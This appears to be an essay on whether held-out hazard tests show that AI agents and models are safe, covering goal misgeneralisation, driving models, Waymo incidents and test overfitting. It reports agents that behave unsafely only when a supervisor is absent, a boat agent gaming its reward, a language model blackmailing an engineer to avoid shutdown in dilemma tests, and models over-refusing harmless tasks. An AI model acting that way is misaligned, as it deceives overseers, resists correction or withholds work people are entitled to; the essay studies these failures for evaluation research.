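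Making the buzzsaws invisible is a useful control for the edit. The edit increased deaths by only about 39% as much as invisibility did, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Even with invisible buzzsaws, the agent completed about two thirds of the levels, so passing a level is weak evidence that an agent perceived the hazard in it. A small test could also miss the original network's buzzsaw deaths, because at a rate of 0.37% there is a 69% chance of seeing none in 100 levels.

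Hilton and colleagues also looked for signs of overfitting inside the network. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the predicted chance of success rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

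The same generator made the training and test levels, so none of these hazards was held out. Attribution can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) points out that agents playing Pong can appear to follow the ball while relying on the opponent's behaviour. Editing the network or changing the scene gives stronger evidence than attribution of what an agent uses.

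### Competent agents that pursue the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) held out the position of a goal rather than a hazard. In their CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

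The researchers then asked what the agent was pursuing. PPO trains a policy and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

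They also proposed a formal way to separate a wrong goal from a memorised route. For a path $\tau$, they compare

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\quad\text{with}\quad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $R$ ranges over possible goals, $d$ over fixed rules of behaviour, and $\eta$ is the weight each has beforehand. In a small gridworld, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

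An agent with the wrong goal can still score fairly well. *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, found that a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels. The standard trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, and the researchers suggest that it may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. A test therefore needs a base rate for an agent that ignores the object in question, and the invisible buzzsaws also provide one.

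The reason the agent ignores the coin is less certain. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should request help. Given the game image, this policy requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. Given only the agent's internal features, it requested help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. But they took the features from the network's second-to-last layer, while Hilton and colleagues found features that respond to coins in an earlier layer of their own network. An agent could therefore detect a coin in an early layer and discard the information later.

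In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels during training greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

Other games need more variation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) trained agents to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, it was enough for the dish not to mark it in about 1% of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the wrong goal fails in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, pursuing it lowers average return by at most $\alpha$.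 At 1%, the loss is at most 0.01, and training may never correct it. The same would apply to lava that is rarely away from its usual place.

They therefore selected training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Regret is high on levels where the wrong goal fails, so the agent practises on those levels more often. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner maze too. The method worked less well in a more complex game, where the researchers had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts.

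In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. They fitted a score to each object, and in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from early in training persisted after the researchers changed the goal. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance whether an agent trained on orange lava will respond to its colour or its shape.

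Researchers can read the cause of a failure directly from some policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies that are decision trees. The researchers used one to detect goal misgeneralisation in the MiniGrid version of the lava world, where the goal and lava stayed in fixed positions during training. A retrained tree then solved maps with random goal and lava positions.

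### Detecting a hazard without avoiding it

Cercola and colleagues tested the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 with stationary obstacles in its lane. Its planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there.

The model's plans depended mainly on the car's current speed. In 273 recorded scenes, the distance it planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. In another test, when the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

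They then fed the obstacle's exact position into the part of the model that generates the path, without retraining anything. Collisions in the plans fell to 14.5%, all involving obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The model could therefore plan a stop at 12 metres or more, but had failed to act on what it detected. In most of its original plans at 8 metres, the vehicle braked almost to a standstill and still hit the obstacle, so some of those failures occurred because the obstacle was too close.

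A successful probe shows only that a model contains information, and its score can exaggerate how much. Basu and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to assess 400 patient descriptions, of which 144 described hazards. The model identified 45% of the hazards. A probe of its internal activity scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But doctors had written 132 of the hazardous descriptions, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each description would score about 0.83. The best of four methods for steering the model's internal activity corrected only 24% of the missed hazards.

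The text a language model writes can also show what it has noticed. Alt's tasks pair an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene, and models identified the danger before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. One model noted that mixing two bottles would release chlorine gas, then poured anyway, planning to mention the gas in its report. But when controlling the simulated arm or a text version of it, models never mentioned the hazard in 32% of unsafe episodes. Some of these models may not have recognised the danger, though Alt could see little of some models' reasoning.

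### When caution looks like safety

An agent can get a perfect score for avoiding harm by doing nothing. When Cercola and colleagues fed VaVAM, another driving model, the same frame repeatedly instead of a video, its planned paths never hit an obstacle because they were too short to reach one.

In *SayDo*, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10% of hazardous episodes in every setting. But when operating the robot step by step, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished, compared with 9–12% for the other four models. They often stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless liquids.

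Alt also added safe ways to carry out the dangerous instructions, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Having these options distinguishes a model that can work around a danger from one that can only refuse. During step-by-step control, both GPT models completed the task safely in 16% of episodes and declined or asked a question in 84%. Claude Fable 5.2 completed it safely in 53% and acted unsafely in 3%.

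During step-by-step control, 37% of unfinished controls followed a failed robot command, partly because of the simulated arm's limited reach. Counting these as refusals would make the models look more cautious than they were.

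## Does passing such a test show that an agent is safe in the world?

Suppose a robot does well in a test on hazards held out of its training, and its makers conclude that it will seldom do harm in use. Their conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The hazards in the test were new to the agent.
2. They resemble the new hazards that the agent will meet in use.
3. Nobody tuned the agent, or the method that trained it, to the test.
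4. The score captures the harm that matters.
5. The test included enough cases.

A strong premise does not make up for a weak one. For example, a million test levels that only rearrange the lava would satisfy the fifth premise but would not show how the robot responds to a live cable.

### Was the hazard new?

Researchers who control all of an agent's training can check the first premise directly by searching the training levels for the hazard. They usually can't do this with a pretrained model, but they can at least rule out that it read about the test if its pretraining ended before the test was published. This was true of the language models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test. The models could still have read similar stories, and the researchers think science fiction probably taught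 them how an AI would behave in such a scenario.

A test can also be less new to the agent than it looks. Researchers often trained driving agents in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them in another, where two methods, LbC and DIM, succeeded almost 100% of the time. Filos, Tigas and colleagues objected in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) that the agents could train on the same traffic scenarios that the test used. They built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA scenes with roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which the agents encounter in training.

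The methods imitate an expert driver instead of learning from reward. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Method | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbC | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| DIM | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

RIP is the researchers' own method. It trains several models on the same demonstrations, and each model $k$ estimates how likely the expert would be to drive path $y$ in scene $x$. Leaving out a term for reaching the goal, the car takes the path

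$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x),$$

which is the one whose lowest estimate is highest. The Lavaland robot used the same kind of worst-case planning. It helped here too, though the car still failed in most of the roundabout runs. The models' disagreement four seconds before a crash was a useful warning sign. When the car used that disagreement to decide when to ask an expert for help, its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations it received.

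The first premise was therefore false for the usual two-town test, at least for road layout, so the test's near-perfect scores were evidence about performance on familiar kinds of road.

### Do the test hazards resemble real ones?

The lava in most tests is visible, stays still, causes harm at the next step and comes from a list written by the designer. Many real hazards often differ in these respects. Black ice is hard to see, and an insulin overdose takes time to act. A driver who runs a red light is a moving danger that no designer placed there. Hazards can also combine. A wet floor and a trailing cable may each be manageable alone, but someone can slip on one and fall on the other.

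Designers can add these properties to their tests, and some have. SafeDarkRoom hides its obstacles, the diabetes experiment includes delayed harm, and *EnvTrap* makes ordinary objects dangerous through their arrangement. But these tests mostly add one difficulty at a time, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twenty kinds of hazard form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some changes are also rarely tested. Wibowo and colleagues classified a selection of earlier studies and found none that tested a change in how the agent observes the world, such as one caused by a dirty camera.

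A test may also differ from ordinary use because the agent can recognise it. The 2017 gridworlds suite includes a level where the short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. Leike and colleagues found that both of their agents learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was absent. A test with the supervisor always present would have missed this. The researchers compare the problem to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test, and suggest inspecting agents at random times.

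### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have a good safety record but have still mishandled a real hazard. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that three of the taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

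On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets. The company says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but according to the department, its cars continued to enter active construction zones. The new restrictions will stay until the company shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

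This was not a held-out test, and construction zones were not new to Waymo by November. They are hard because they combine changes that benchmarks usually make separately. Workers can close a lane that was open and safe to drive in the day before. The road surface stays the same, so the cars have to detect the closure from cones, signs and parked vehicles. The layout also varies from site to site, and the patrol cars that hold back traffic are moving. The Waymo cars may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and failed to act on it, and those faults would need different corrections.

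The company's overall record is strong. Sataua reports its figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, over which its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than similar human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that this study included no highway driving, so it cannot settle the question about freeways.

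An excellent average is compatible with a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose a driverless car has 0.18 times as many crashes as human drivers on 99.9% of its miles and ten times as many on the other 0.1%, and that the human crash rate is the same on both. The overall ratio is

$$0.999\times0.18+0.001\times10\approx0.19.$$

The company would report 81% fewer crashes instead of 82%, so the regulator and the company could both be right. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published a crash rate for Waymo's cars in freeway closures.

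Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a system that differs from the current one. A held-out test has the same limitation, because its result describes only the version of the agent that was tested.

### Letting outsiders choose the novelty

Researchers who design both an agent and its test tend to include surprises they have thought of and prepared for. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to avoid this. In its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, it criticised evaluations in which the people developing a solution also create the novelty.

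In SAIL-ON, some teams built programs that generate novel situations, others built agents, and a government team evaluated the results. The generator teams had to ensure that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict these situations. DARPA also required each agent to face more than one domain, so that a team could not specialise in a single game. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the kinds of change in the programme's scheme as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard versions.

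One of the domains was the board game Monopoly. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe an agent that played series of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point in each series, the evaluators introduced a change and kept it for the remaining games. They did not tell the researchers which changes were possible. Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games. Its results after the hardest changes were as follows:

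| Change | Series in which the agent detected it | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of property or action | 48% | 29% |
| New values, such as different rents | 75% | 62% |
| New positions or colour groups for properties | 32% | 82% |

Four equal players would each win 25% of the time, so the new classes removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. The agent was a hand-coded planner that estimated the value of each position from quantities such as rents and dice probabilities, and it updated those quantities when they changed. But those quantities could fail to cover a new class of object. The agent did very well with rearranged properties although it usually failed to report the change, so detecting a novelty and coping with it are separate skills.

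SAIL-ON's separation of teams makes the first and third premises much more credible but supports the second less. The researchers knew the domain would be Monopoly and could prepare for changes to dice and rents, whereas the makers of a household robot don't know which part of the house will change. Losing at Monopoly also harms nobody, so the win rates measure adaptability, and the test has no separate measure of safety.

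DARPA also partly funded NovGrid, the gridworld toolkit by Balloch and colleagues that can make lava harmless. None of its 11 ready-made changes introduces a new danger. The closest one makes the agent's moves unreliable, so a route beside lava becomes riskier.

NovGrid mostly measures how well an agent recovers from a change. In the researchers' demonstration, a PPO agent learned to open a door with one of two keys, and after 500,000 steps they changed which key worked. Without further learning, the agent scored only 0.05 more than one that moved at random. It took about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of about 0.8. Recovery is useful to measure when a mistake only leaves a door locked. But if the novelty is a live cable, the agent's behavior at first contact matters most, and only the score before further learning describes that.

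### How a public test wears out

Publishing a test lets other people check the results, but it also gradually undermines the third premise. A researcher can obey every rule about training data and still tune a method to the test by trying several versions and reporting the best.

Chance alone can then produce an improvement. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true catastrophe rate of 10%, and the researcher tests each on 100 levels. A single version has about a 6% chance of five catastrophes or fewer. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does that well is

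$$1-(1-0.058)^{20}\approx0.70.$$

The researcher could probably report a catastrophe rate of 5% or less without having made the agent any safer. When many groups use the same levels and copy whatever scored best, the same selection happens across the field.

Later researchers have reused public tests such as CARNOVEL. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) scores a new method on CARNOVEL's scenes and compares it with DIM and RIP. There is no sign that anyone tuned the method to those scenes, but people who design driving agents now expect roundabouts.

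Kutasov and colleagues measured what happens when developers go further and train on cases like those in the test. Their test put language models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such scenarios. The researchers then fine-tuned it in several ways:

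| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of refusals in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the latter | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | About the same improvement |

The models trained on dilemmas like those in the test did not do better on the separate measures in an automated audit. The model trained to give advice did better, although its training looked much less like the test and used about 28 times less text than the largest training set. The researchers warn that training directly on such a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

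These results concern dishonest or harmful conduct by language models, and most of the experiments trained the models on example answers rather than with reinforcement learning, which reportedly had similar effects. The same mechanism should apply to lava. An agent trained on a hundred variants of the two lava world test maps would pass that test but would have learned very little about cables.

Developers can reasonably reply that they ought to fix the failures a test reveals. Kutasov and colleagues agree for narrow faults, such as one specific trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Training on the fault is enough if it is the whole problem, but if it is a symptom of something broader, the developers need a second test that played no part in the repair. That test also becomes less informative if they consult it often enough. Hidden levels, fresh levels for each evaluation and hazards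 that someone else invents, as in the guard experiment with *EnvTrap*, slow this decline.

### Does the score capture the harm?

The two incidents in November would not add to Waymo's count of injury crashes, because nobody was hurt. The regulator was concerned with what could have happened to workers and other drivers in the closure. Injury crashes are the harm itself, so they are the better final measure. But they are rare, and a company that waits for enough of them to reveal a problem lets people get hurt. Entries into closures happen more often, so they give earlier warning if they predict crashes.

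Different measures of the same runs can also rank agents differently. In the roundabouts of CARNOVEL, Filos and colleagues recorded slightly fewer accidents and violations per kilometre for LbC than for RIP, but LbC completed only 8% of runs safely, compared with 42% for RIP. The difference in violations is small enough to be chance, but someone who looked only at that measure could choose LbC.

One good answer to this objection is to keep a second score that the agent never receives. Leike and colleagues do this in five of their gridworlds. In one, a boat earns points for driving over arrows around a track, but the hidden score counts laps. The agents learned to go back and forth over the same arrow, collecting points without completing the course. In four of the five gridworlds, the agents earned high rewards while doing badly on the hidden score.

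Someone still has to write the hidden score, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their scores works only for the level it was written for. If the designer of a household test counts only broken vases, a robot that avoids the vases but leaves the gas on will get a perfect score. People who review complete episodes can find some of these omissions, especially if they did not design the test.

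### Enough cases, and cases of what

An agent that avoids catastrophe on all 100 test levels could still have a catastrophe rate of about 3%. Simulators can easily generate many more levels, so having enough test cases is often the easiest premise to satisfy. Some researchers have also proved limits on how poorly a robot will perform in environments it has never encountered.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat each environment, such as a field of obstacles, as a random draw from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$. They train on $N$ independent draws and scale the cost of each run to lie between 0 and 1. Instead of one policy, they learn a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the robot picks at random. They compare it with $P_0$, a distribution chosen before training. A standard form of the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately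 correct") then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\le \hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, and $\hat C(P)$ is the average cost in the training ones. The KL term measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$. Moving it far weakens the guarantee, because the policies may have adapted to peculiarities of the training environments.

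Suppose a robot never collides in 1,000 training environments, the KL term is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The formula gives an upper bound of 9.7% on its expected collision rate in new environments. With 100,000 training environments and the same KL term, the bound would be 1.0%.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated ground robot on 1,000 obstacle fields and obtained a guarantee that it would cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. A small drone had a guarantee of 88.6% and succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This is impressive for a learned policy with a depth sensor, but most people would not call a robot safe if it could collide in about one crossing out of nine.

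The bound also concerns an average over environments. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) makes it stricter by scoring each environment on its worst moment, so a robot can't offset a near-collision with a long stretch of safe movement. In the second of the method's three stages, a backup policy also overrides unsafe actions during training. The researchers tested the result on a four-legged robot in real buildings. Their guarantee still averages over environments, so it could hold even if a few buildings were very dangerous, as long as most were safe.

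The more serious limitation is the assumption that new environments come from $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ contains lava but no cables, cables contribute nothing to $C_{\mathcal D}$, so the bound would be just as good for a robot that picks up every cable it finds. Training on more environments from $\mathcal D$ tightens the guarantee but doesn't extend it to cables.

Majumdar and colleagues also describe an extension to tests from a different distribution. Any useful guarantee of this sort needs some limit on the difference. For costs between 0 and 1, a simple version is

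$$C_{\mathcal D'}(P)\le C_{\mathcal D}(P)+\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D,\mathcal D'),$$

where $\mathcal D'$ is the new distribution and TV is the total variation distance. In SafeDarkRoom, that distance is about 0.49 for the position of a single obstacle, and it can only be larger for a whole level. A guaranteed cost of 0.05 on the training levels would therefore become a limit of at least 0.54 on the shifted ones. If every new environment contains a hazard that $\mathcal D$ never produces, the distance is 1 and the inequality gives no information at all.

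Using such a bound for real deployment requires knowing how far the world differs from the training environments. Measurements might show this for weather or the density of obstacles, but not for hazards that nobody has thought of, so for those the second premise has to be argued on other grounds.

### What a failure is worth

Simple tests can still be worth running, even if a pass means little. Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. They argue that if an algorithm behaves unsafely on a small grid where nothing else is difficult, it is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world that is much harder to test. They also caution that a pass can't rule problems out.

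Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that half of all methods are safe in the relevant sense, that 90% of the safe ones pass a simple test and that 60% of the unsafe ones pass it too. Then

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6,$$

while a method that fails has only a 20% chance of being safe. A pass raises the probability by 10 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 30. If years of tuning to the public levels raise the unsafe methods' pass rate to 85%, a pass raises the probability to only 51%.

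An agent that has not learned the training level will fail the test for reasons unrelated to new hazards, so testers should first confirm that it performs well in training. Leike and colleagues had to adjust their agents a good deal before the agents reliably collected even the visible reward. A small network's failure after training on one map is also weak evidence about how a large model trained on millions of roads would behave. But it does show that the training method alone is not enough to produce caution about moved lava, so anyone who wants to rely on that method for a larger system has to explain what the larger system adds.
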